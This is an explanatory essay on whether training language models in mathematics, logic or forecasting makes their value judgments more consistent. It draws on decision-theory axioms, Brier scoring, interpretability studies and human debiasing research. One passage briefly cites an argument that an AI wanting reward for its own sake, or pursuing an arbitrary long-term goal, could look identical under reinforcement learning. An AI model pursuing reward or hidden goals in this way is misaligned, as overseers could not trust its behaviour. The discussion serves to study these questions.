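# Does training a language model in mathematics, logic or forecasting make its value judgments more consistent?

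## What does the question ask?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers now train the strongest models heavily on problems in mathematics and logic, because a computer can check the answers. Some researchers also train models to forecast events and give probabilities that reflect their uncertainty. People also ask these models questions that have no answer key, such as which of two policies is better, whether to take a gamble, or whether a lie was wrong. The question is whether training on checkable problems also makes a model's answers to value questions more consistent with one another.

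Suppose a user asks a model that can solve olympiad problems whether it prefers $3,000, labelled A, or a car, labelled B, and it replies "A". The user then swaps the labels, and the model replies "A" again. It has now chosen the money once and the car once, though the options are the same. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports this pair of replies from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without special training in reasoning. How common the pattern is depends a good deal on the model and the sort of question, and a 2026 model may well not behave this way.

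Mazeika and colleagues think the two replies indicate a tie rather than a contradiction, because the prompt allowed only "A" or "B" and the model answered "A" both times. When they changed the sum, the model picked the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. So even in this small example, it is unclear whether there is any inconsistency for training to remove.

### How a model comes to solve olympiad problems

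Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?"

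In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate example answers, again piece by piece. After SFT, the model answers the question about France with "Paris".

In preference training, people, or models used in their place, compare two whole answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the older method, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons and then adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, but developers also used it early on to make models less harmful, so it can directly change answers that involve value judgments.

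Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program checks each final answer, and the developer adjusts the weights so that attempts like the correct ones become more likely. This cycle repeats, often many times over the same problems. A common version scores each attempt by its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every score is zero and the problem provides no training signal. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

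In *What Broke & Why*, an engineer's account of such training runs, Verma (2026) sums up the stages by saying that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and RLVR teaches judgment. "Judgment" here means getting a checkable answer right. In RLVR on mathematics, a program marks the model's answers to problems such as integrals, but never its answer about the money and the car. If the training changes that answer anyway, this is an example of transfer, which means a change in behaviour on tasks that the training did not contain.

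A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers, and a conversational model is one without that training. Some reasoning models learn to do this through distillation, which is SFT on the outputs of another model that has already had extensive RLVR, rather than through RLVR of their own. Training can also combine several stages. DeepSeek R1, which made RLVR famous in early 2025, went through a first round of SFT, a large RLVR run, more SFT on about 800,000 examples (roughly a quarter of them general requests), and a final stage that mixed checkable problems with preference training. By 2026 some developers were training separate specialist models and distilling them all into one. To attribute a finished model's behaviour to its training in mathematics, one has to account for the other training too.

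Most of the training at issue is in mathematics and logic, and all of it is loosely called probabilistic rigor. In both subjects, a final answer is right or wrong, and the standard reward carries no information about how sure the model was. Forecasting adds that information, because a forecaster states a probability and the event later happens or doesn't. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast very useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell wet days from dry ones.

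The Brier score also rewards forecasts that discriminate between cases. It is the squared gap (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. When the event's real chance is q, the average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = q. Stating a probability above or below q therefore gives a worse score on average.

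Both measures compare stated probabilities with what happens. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, whether or not they are accurate. If a model gives a 60% probability that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% probability that it won't, it is incoherent whatever the weather, because the two add up to 120%. A 99% probability that the Earth is flat and a 1% probability that it isn't are coherent, even though they are inaccurate.

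### What counts as consistent

When a question has a right answer, sensitivity to the order of the options lowers a model's accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, test for this by putting the correct option in each of four positions in turn and comparing the scores. The question about the money and the car has no correct option, so we can only compare the model's answers with one another. There are several ways to do this.

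At a minimum, a consistent model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) call this decisiveness in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, a study of how models choose between gambles. If p is the share of repeats in which the model picks one of the two options, decisiveness is the larger of p and 1 − p, averaged over questions. A model that gives the same answer nine times in ten on every question scores 0.9, and one that chooses at random scores about 0.5.

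A stricter test is whether the answer stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded. A model fails it if it ranks a new school above "a tax cut" but below "lower taxes". Ge and colleagues measure order consistency as 1 minus the average gap between the values of p in the two orders. In the opening example, a model that always answers "A" picks the money every time in one order and never in the other. Its order consistency is 0 but its decisiveness is 1, the maximum, so a high score on repetition alone means very little.

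Transitivity requires that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. A violation is a cycle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, look for a less obvious cycle, in which a model picks A over B and would pick an improved A over A, but picks B over the improved A. An example would be choosing ten new hospital beds over a park and twenty beds over ten, but the park over twenty beds.

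Coherent preferences are choices that a single ranking or utility function could have produced. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When no chance is involved, only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 represents the same preferences as 1, 50, 1000. In these definitions, "preference" means a pattern of choices and need not imply that the model wants anything. Mazeika and colleagues think these patterns amount to values in a meaningful sense, but one can use their definitions without agreeing.

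A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine choices between gambles. The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each payoff weighted by its probability, so an even chance of $30 or $10 has an expected value of $20. Expected utility is the same average taken over utilities instead of dollars. Suppose the utilities of $10, $20 and $30 are 0, 0.6 and 1. Someone with these utilities prefers a sure $20 to a gamble between $30 and $10 until the chance of $30 passes 60%. Someone who goes by expected value switches at 50%. Both are consistent. Choices are inconsistent only when no single set of utilities could produce them all, as when someone gambles at 55%, declines at 65% and gambles again at 75%. A model whose choices move towards expected value after training may therefore have become less cautious without becoming more consistent.

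Moral consistency means giving the same moral verdict when only morally irrelevant features of the case change, such as wording or order. A model that condemns Anna for reading her sister's diary should also condemn Ben for reading his sister's diary. Deciding which features are irrelevant is partly a moral judgment.

### The four axioms

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that a person's choices between gambles can be described as maximizing expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions, called axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) turns each axiom into a test for language models, and its prompts are a good introduction to the axioms.

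Completeness requires that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A chooser who cannot compare them violates completeness. One test offers a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, in both orders, and permits the replies "A", "B" and "Indifferent".

Transitivity means that the model's judgments contain no cycles. In one example, the model judges each pair among three options: telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth, which results in a death, and staying silent, which also results in a death.

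Continuity requires that if one option is best, another worst and a third in between, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the third. This means no outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. In the test, the model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The model should switch from the sure $20 to the gamble once and not switch back.

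Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. For example, someone who prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when the remaining 33% chance pays $10 in both cases.

A chooser who meets all four conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, and anyone who maximises expected utility meets all four. This means there is a function u such that the chooser likes gamble L at least as much as gamble M exactly when the average of u under L is at least its average under M. The choices determine u except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. The classic arguments for obeying the conditions use money pumps and Dutch books, which are schemes for draining money from people with cyclic preferences or incoherent probabilities.

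Two details of the tests affect what their scores mean. For continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues tell the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a good score shows that the model can follow a stated goal, but not that its choices are consistent without one. The studies also treat the order of the options differently. If a model answers "A" both before and after the options are swapped, Tak and colleagues count a failure of completeness, whereas Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders and record a 50–50 tie, which completeness permits. Only Tak and colleagues let the model say that it is indifferent.

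### What each comparison can show

Suppose a reasoning model does turn out more consistent than some other model. What explains the difference depends on what the other model was.

The comparison may be between two settings of the same model. Many recent systems have a thinking mode, which can be turned on to let the model write out its working before it answers. The weights are the same in both settings, so the difference comes from what happens at answer time. If the prompt also stays the same, the comparison can show whether writing out the working makes this model's answers more or less consistent. Some studies change the prompt too. Ajayi and colleagues, for example, switch to one written for reasoning. The comparison cannot show what the training did, because the model has had all of its training in both settings.

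The other model may instead be a sibling, built from the same base but without the reasoning training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which, unusually, released the data for every stage of training. One base model became both Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its working, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but on different data. The Think examples include long written working, while the Instruct data add practice in calling software functions and favour short replies. A gap in consistency between the two would be evidence that something among these differences matters, but it would not single out mathematics as the cause.

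Sibling comparisons have a further problem because Think usually deliberates before answering when researchers test it, and Instruct does not. Ge and colleagues use sibling pairs, including Olmo 3, to look for the influence of mathematical training. Tak and colleagues compare Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models to isolate the role of deliberation. A difference between the two models could come from the training or the deliberation, and this comparison alone cannot separate them.

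A little arithmetic separates them. Let a be the consistency score of a model without the reasoning training, answering directly; b the score of the trained model, also answering directly; and c the score of the trained model with its working written out. Then

c − a = (c − b) + (b − a).

The sibling comparison measures c − a, plus the effect of the other differences in data. Switching thinking mode on and off measures c − b. The effect of training by itself is b − a. If a, b and c were 60, 62 and 80, for example, training would appear to add 20 points, but 18 of them would come from thinking at answer time. Training might still account for some of those 18 points if it improved the steps the model writes out. Testing this would also require asking the untrained model to write out its steps, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does with four small models.

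Measuring b − a properly requires a controlled training run, in which researchers test one model before and after the training in question, with nothing else done to it in between. Ettinger and colleagues provide something close in Olmo 3 RL-Zero Math, which they made by applying RLVR on mathematics directly to the base model. They made versions for code and for following precise instructions in the same way, so a researcher could check whether mathematics has effects that other reinforcement learning doesn't. This design supports the causal claim people usually have in mind, though only for that model and that amount of training. But a base model barely answers questions at all, so part of any gain in consistency may just be the model starting to reply in the required format. Starting from a model that has already had SFT avoids most of this problem.

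Even a well-run comparison would not show whether the model's value judgments are good. A model that ranked outcomes by how many people they hurt, preferring those that hurt the most, could satisfy all four axioms and give the same answer in every order and wording. It could also be well calibrated, and would then be fairly good at predicting which option does the most harm. Ajayi and colleagues distinguish coherent values from reasonable ones, by which they mean values within the range that a pluralistic society can accept, and they hold that trust requires both. People also disagree about whether more consistency is desirable.

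## Is there a reason in theory to expect the transfer?

The Dutch book argument applies to beliefs, and the money pump argument applies to preferences. Coherence in one is not equivalent to coherence in the other, so training a model to give coherent probabilities does not necessarily make its preferences coherent. The case for transfer therefore has to rest on how the training happens to generalise.

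### Dutch books and money pumps

Suppose the model that gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to no rain treats those probabilities as fair prices. It will then pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets, it pays $1.20 and gets back $1, losing 20 cents whatever the weather. If it had given each outcome 40%, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from it for 80 cents and collected $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side is called a Dutch book.

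The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that only incoherent probabilities have this weakness. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes training penalties built on theorems of this kind, states the result precisely. A set of probabilities for finitely many events is safe from every Dutch book if and only if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. The model that is 99% sure the Earth is flat passes this test. A bookmaker would have to know something about the Earth to win money from it, whereas he could win money from the 60–60 model without knowing anything about the weather.

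The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects objections to these arguments. Someone with incoherent probabilities can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker who can exploit them, and they would be sure to gain if each bet were reversed. On a strict reading, the argument also requires certainty about every logical truth. Someone who gives 50% to an unproved theorem that happens to be true is open to a sure loss, even if 50% is a sensible response to the evidence. Skill in mathematics bears directly on this kind of coherence, because a model that can prove more theorems is uncertain about fewer logical truths.

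A money pump does not require probabilities. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates this with a story about a university dean in 1955. An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because that pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige and pays only a little less. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate professorship. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the academic has the contract she began with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

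Gustafsson agrees that nobody who foresaw these swaps would go along with them. If the professor knows all the offers in advance, she can work out that the second swap leads to the third, so she takes the $6,000 job and stops. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean now starts by asking for $20 to leave her contract alone. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She would accept the assistant post at the end, since she prefers it to her current contract. Turning down the associate post would therefore make her an assistant professor, and she prefers the associate post to that, so she would accept it. Refusing to pay would thus make her an associate professor, and she would rather be a full professor with $20 less. She pays, although she could have kept the same contract for free by refusing all three offers.

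Money-pump arguments for the other axioms are weaker. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that a chooser who cannot compare some options can escape every pump for completeness by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they are in doubt too. The pump against the academic's circular preferences does not need that assumption, because she has a definite preference within each pair.

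She could also be a perfect forecaster. Her three preferences involve no uncertainty, so correcting her probabilities would leave them circular. Conversely, the 60–60 model may always prefer more money to less and still lose its 20 cents because of its beliefs alone. *There are no coherence theorems* states that Dutch book arguments "place no constraints whatsoever on an agent's preferences". Andrews adds that a model could have consistent beliefs and consistent preferences and still fail to combine them. For example, it might give one horse a 70% chance and its only rival 30%, prefer $100 to nothing, and yet pick the ticket that pays $100 if the rival wins.

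There is one theoretical link, but it runs from preferences to beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms, one can infer a coherent set of probabilities from those choices. The theorem does not guarantee that training a model to give coherent probabilities will make its choices satisfy the axioms.

Both arguments also concern what a rational agent ought to do. They would predict how a trained model behaves only if its training penalized the losses they describe, and RLVR on mathematics doesn't include any trades that could cause those losses.

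### The Brier reward and beliefs

Forecasting does put pressure on beliefs. The average Brier score, q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² for a stated probability p and a real chance q, multiplies out to q − 2pq + p², which is the same as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) depends only on the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Since a forecaster doesn't know the real chance, she does best to state her honest estimate. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone who believes an event has a 60% chance. Her expected penalty is 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.2425 if she says 65%.

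Some penalties reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome rather than its square, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60%, 0.47 for saying 65% and only 0.40 for saying 100%.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier score penalty to RLVR. The model gives an answer and a confidence p, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of p. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is q² − (p − q)². This is again highest when p = q, where it equals q², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting p = 0, because the reward is then 0.

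A Brier reward also favours coherence, even if nobody checks that the probabilities add up. The 60–60 forecast about rain has a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while a 50–50 forecast has 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Predd and colleagues prove more generally that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a better score however things turn out, and that if a set is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every case. An incoherent model that is given Brier penalties on related events could therefore always reduce its total penalty by becoming coherent. Whether training makes it coherent is an empirical question, and the theorem does not apply to preferences.

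### Two models with the same reward

Suppose two forecasters, Clara and David, both give a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and it rains on 70 of them. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.21. For holidays, David ranks the coast above the mountains and the mountains above the city. Clara has the same two preferences, but she also prefers the city to the coast, so her preferences are circular. Any reward based on their forecasts would be the same for both. Even asking Clara to forecast her own choices wouldn't lower her reward, because she could say she is 100% likely to swap a trip to the coast for one to the city and be right every time.

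The same holds for language models. In RLVR and in forecasting, the reward depends on the question and the model's reply. Two models that respond alike to every training question earn the same reward, even if they would choose differently between hospital beds and a park. The reward therefore doesn't favour the model with the more consistent ranking. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more broadly that an AI that wants reward for its own sake, one with a patchwork of habits for different contexts, and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

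Training on checkable problems can still affect a model's value judgments, because every update changes weights that the model also uses to answer questions about values. But any such change is a side effect of how the training generalises, and it could as easily make the judgments less consistent as more. To expect an improvement, we need an explanation of how what the model learns from these problems would also make its value judgments more consistent. There are at least three possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

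### A procedure that carries over

A model that solves thousands of probability problems may learn to work out a number for each option and compare the numbers. When someone later offers it a choice between a sure $30 and a 40% chance of $100, it may compute 0.4 × $100 = $40 and take the gamble. As long as an option's number doesn't depend on the alternative, a model that chooses this way can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's is also higher than C's. This would make the model's choices more consistent, but it would also make a cautious model less cautious.

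Learned procedures sometimes carry over. Andrews cites work by Qiu and colleagues, who trained language models to imitate a Bayesian model, which revises its probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. The language models improved on new tasks as well. But this procedure is for updating beliefs, and the evidence concerns probabilistic reasoning rather than values.

Some moral questions contain no numbers to calculate with, such as whether a nurse should tell a dying man that his son is in prison. The model could invent numbers for the man's distress and his right to know, but its verdict will vary unless it invents similar numbers each time. If transfer works through calculation, we should see large gains in consistency on gambles, smaller gains on moral questions that involve numbers of lives, and very small gains on questions like the nurse's. Most of the gain should also depend on the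 model writing out its working.

A looser version of the idea, which predicts more transfer, is that training in mathematics and logic may instil a habit of stating a general rule and checking cases against it. If Anna and Ben each read their sister's diary, a model with that habit might judge them both by the same rule. But the habit would have to carry over from proofs, where a single exception refutes a rule, to ethics, where people expect most rules to have exceptions and disagree about what they are.

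### Less randomness

A model can also become more consistent without learning anything about how to choose. Suppose it has a perfectly good ranking, with tea above coffee and coffee above juice, but in each comparison it picks the wrong drink with probability e, independently of the other comparisons. Its three choices form a cycle in two cases. Either it gets only tea against juice wrong, with probability e(1 − e)², or it gets that one right and the other two wrong, with probability e²(1 − e). Together these come to

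e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

When e falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the chance of a cycle falls from 16% to 4.75%, a drop of about 70%, even though the underlying ranking hasn't changed. A model that chooses at random produces a cycle only 25% of the time, so a low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems.

Reinforcement learning could plausibly lower e, because it makes rewarded responses more likely and others less likely, which may make a model less variable in general. Damani and colleagues report a similar effect for confidence, which varied less across repeated attempts that reached the same answer. But their reward directly penalised bad confidence estimates, so this is weak evidence that choices the reward didn't cover would also become less variable.

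Less randomness helps only where the errors are random. The habit of answering "A" in either order is systematic, so a less random model would do it more reliably. If the model's underlying preferences run in a circle, less randomness makes its answers less consistent. Its three choices form a cycle when all of them follow its preferences or all go against them, which has probability (1 − e)³ + e³, or 52% at e = 0.2 and 86% at e = 0.05. One way to test the explanation is to ask each question many times before and after training and compare the majority answers. If training has only removed noise, they should be the same.

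Unlike calculation, this mechanism should work just as well on moral questions without numbers, provided that the model's answers to them also become less random. Suppose a model condemns Anna and Ben 80% of the time each. If it judges the two cases independently, its verdicts differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. If it condemned each of them 95% of the time, the verdicts would differ in only 9.5% of pairs. The model would look much fairer, but its usual verdict on reading diaries would be the same. If it condemned Anna more often than Ben because of their names, reducing the randomness would not remove that bias.

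### A shared representation of confidence and preference

The remaining possibility is that a model uses the same internal representation for "this attempt is going well" and "this option is good". Training that changed one would then change the other.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) searched Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, for a general representation of how well things are going. "Value" here is the reinforcement-learning term for how likely the current attempt is to succeed. They had a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. For the paragraph after the player works out the rule, the researchers recorded Qwen's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each piece of text. They then subtracted the average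 activations before the key word or mark, such as the dash, from the average after it. The value axis is the mean of these differences over all the conversations. On 25 new rules, it separated text before and after the key word or mark with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The axis also tracked confidence in tasks very different from this game. When the researchers asked the model whether its answer to a competition mathematics problem was correct, the reading along the axis was higher on "yes" than on "no". The reading dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Adding the axis to the activations made the model backtrack less and predict success more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

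Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick one particular word from a short list. On average, the copies went from picking their word 27% of the time to 88%. The axis gave that word the highest reading in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When the researchers asked a copy to use its favoured word in variable names, it wrote code with fewer comments, as the original model did when they steered it towards confidence. So confidence and preference seem to have some connection, but the readings rose much less than the choices did. Also, training on a preference raised confidence here, whereas transfer would require an effect in the other direction.

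In an appendix, the researchers strengthened the value axis on one option while the model was reading the list, but the model did not pick that option more often. The rate peaked at about 38% with almost no steering and fell when they steered in either direction. Steering along a different axis, which they call the boundary axis, raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. They built this axis by comparing the paragraph after the player's first +1 with the paragraph before, and they interpret it as a general notion of how good something is. In this model, then, confidence in an attempt and attraction to an option seem to be separate.

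Confidence also did not spread far within mathematics. SFT on a set of short word problems and a set of science questions raised the confidence readings on unseen questions from the same sets, but not on MATH-500, a separate mathematics benchmark. All these results come from one small model, and none involved RLVR.

Reinforcement learning may have a deeper effect. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) chose emoji with no pleasant or unpleasant associations, then rewarded models for reaching one in a maze and punished them for reaching another. The models' internal directions for rewarded and punished moves lined up with those for good and bad emotions. Steering with these directions changed confidence, backtracking and refusals, even in a model that had never been trained on the maze, and the effects persisted when the researchers swapped the emoji. So reward alone engaged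 something evaluative that was already in the model. But when a reader asked whether the model valued the rewarded emoji more generally, Han replied that he thought the result was null, though they had not studied it rigorously.

If the training carries over by making the model more confident, then on a moral question without numbers the model would hedge less and reverse itself less often while working, but rank the options much as before. It might also decline fewer questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that internal signals of confidence drive a model's decision to abstain, rather than separate knowledge of whether its answer would be right.

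Even this requires the model's confidence to extend to questions that have no answer key, and in Qwen3-8B it may not. Jiang and colleagues measured confidence on about 57,000 prompts from real users. It was highest on requests to extract figures from a passage, and among the lowest on "is Taiwan China?" and "is palestine a country?". The base model showed no such pattern, so the pattern must have come from later training. Mathematics training need not be the cause, since developers also train models to be cautious about politics.

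## Does training in statistics, economics or forecasting make people more consistent?

Teachers have long hoped that abstract subjects would improve people's thinking in general. Plato wanted leading citizens to study arithmetic because he believed it made even slow people quicker, and European schools taught logic and Latin for centuries partly for the same reason. In the early 1900s the psychologist Edward Thorndike tested the idea on narrower tasks. He found, for example, that practice at estimating the areas of some rectangles did little to help people with rectangles of another size and shape. Most psychologists concluded that skills hardly spread beyond the task people practise. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett argue in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988) that psychologists gave up too early on the idea that training can improve reasoning more generally.

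Most of the studies since then use problems with right answers. A few test whether people's choices are consistent with each other. The best evidence on moral verdicts comes from studies of professional philosophers.

### Statistical rules in everyday problems

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people that a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the population it comes from (the law of large numbers). Their 347 participants were adults and high-school students in New Jersey. Some read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw red and blue gumballs from an urn. Others read three worked examples, and another group did both. Everyone then answered open questions on topics such as slot machines, athletes and colleges. A coder who didn't know which group had written each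 answer marked whether it used statistical reasoning.

Untrained people used statistics in 42% of their answers. Either kind of training raised this to about 55%, and both together raised it to 64%. Among the answers that used statistics, the share that did so correctly rose from 54% to 71%. People who had only read a one-sentence definition of the law did about as well as those who had read nothing, so the training did more than remind people of something they already knew.

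One question described a student choosing between two colleges. His friends at the first college like it and his friends at the second don't, but after spending a day at each, he prefers the second. A statistical answer is that one day is a small sample. People gave such answers less often to personal questions like this one than to questions about slot machines, but training helped about as much with both, even though all the worked examples were about things that can be measured objectively, such as sporting results. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, it made little difference whether the examples came from the same area as the test question.

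So people applied the rule to problems as different as gumballs and choosing a college. But the training changed only how much weight they gave to the visit as evidence of which college the student would enjoy. It had no bearing on whether the things he wanted from a college were consistent with each other. The training also had a small drawback. On three problems where the sample was large enough, about 16% of trained people wrongly complained that it was too small, compared with about 10% of untrained people.

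Testing people straight after a lesson probably exaggerates the benefit. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett avoided this in their last experiment by telephoning 193 men taking an introductory statistics course and pretending to run a survey about sport. They called a random half in the first week of term and the rest in the last week. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that an exceptional season is partly luck, which is unlikely to repeat. In the first week 16% gave statistical answers, compared with 37% in the last week. On a question about early-season batting averages, the share rose from 50% to 70%. The course made no difference on two other questions, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

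How much people improve at statistical reasoning depends greatly on the subject they study. Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students at the University of Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. Students of psychology and medicine improved, while students of law and chemistry didn't improve reliably. At the University of California, Los Angeles, they compared first-year students with third-year students. In the social branches of psychology, the first-years scored 40.5% and the third-years 64.2%, compared with 29.0% and 33.8% in chemistry. The groups were small, with only 17 and 15 students in the psychology ones, but the pattern matches Michigan's. Chemistry students also use mathematics, but Lehman and colleagues think they didn't improve because the first years of a chemistry degree rarely deal with uncertain events or messy everyday causes.

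Formal logic had even less effect. In a famous puzzle, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and people must decide which to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on the front, there is an even number on the back". The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Lehman and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Cheng, Holyoak and others in which a whole course in logic did not improve performance on such puzzles, but a brief lesson about obligations did. In one problem with the same structure, a health officer in Manila must check that every passenger entering the country has had a cholera inoculation. She needs to look at the forms of entering passengers and the forms that list some other inoculation instead of cholera.

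Law students also got better at conditional problems over two years, which Lehman and colleagues attribute to practice with permissions and duties. Training in logic might instil a habit of checking cases against a rule, but people seem to learn this habit more readily from rules about what someone may or must do than from abstract proofs.

Economics adds rules about choice itself, such as ignoring unrecoverable costs. A woman might walk out of a dull film if her ticket was free but sit through it if she paid $15, although the money is gone either way. If she learns the rule, she will treat the two evenings alike, which makes her choices more consistent. Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett studied the teaching of such rules in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life* (1990). They looked at people who already had extensive training and at novices randomly assigned to a brief lesson.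 Training affected reasoning in both groups, and also the behaviour people reported. Because the assignment was random, the lesson probably caused the change among the novices. But someone who has just learned that economists ignore unrecoverable costs may describe their own behaviour differently without having changed it.

### Training against particular biases

In the best-known example of incoherent beliefs, people read that a fictional woman called Linda cared deeply about social justice as a student. Many then judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is incoherent because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Truong (2022), a master's thesis, repeated and extended a 1989 experiment that taught people to avoid this error using Venn diagrams, which show groups as circles that can overlap or sit inside one another. Participants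 applied the lesson to new problems even when they didn't know its purpose. So people can learn to be more coherent, at least when someone teaches them the law of probability they were breaking.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tried to reduce several biases at once with either a 30-minute video or a detective game that took about an hour. The biases in their first experiment included confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The video explained the biases and gave examples. The game did the same, but also led players to make biased decisions, showed each player how biased their decisions had been, and gave them more practice.

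Among the 243 people who completed the first session, bias scores fell by 46% after the game and 19% after the video. Two months later, those who took a follow-up test still scored below their starting level, by 35% in the game group and 20% in the video group. A second experiment covered other biases, including the tendency to judge probability by resemblance, which causes the Linda error. Scores fell by 32% after the game and 26% after the video, and were still down 24% and 19% after three months.

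The game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, but they improved about as much on three others it didn't cover. Because every participant received some training, we can't tell how much people would have improved just by taking a similar test again. The drop in bias scores may therefore overstate the effect of the training. The evidence that the game worked better than the video is stronger, because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other.

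In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) later tested whether the game would affect a seemingly unrelated decision. They offered it to business students in Paris, who also had to solve a case in class about a motor-racing team, modelled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The team can enter a lucrative race or pay a substantial amount to withdraw. One graph shows the temperatures at which its engine has failed, and another shows those at which it hasn't. Only someone who compares the two will realise that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

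The analysis covered 290 students. Among those who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. According to the paper's abstract, trained students were 29% less likely to race, but these figures give a reduction of about 19%. The effect was no weaker among students who had played six or seven weeks earlier.

The researchers compared students who had signed up for sessions before the class with students who had signed up for sessions after it, rather than assigning them at random. The trained students scored higher on a test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer, so they may have been more careful to begin with. But the difference remained after adjusting for those scores, and it was larger among students who played within three days before or after the class, who were presumably more alike.

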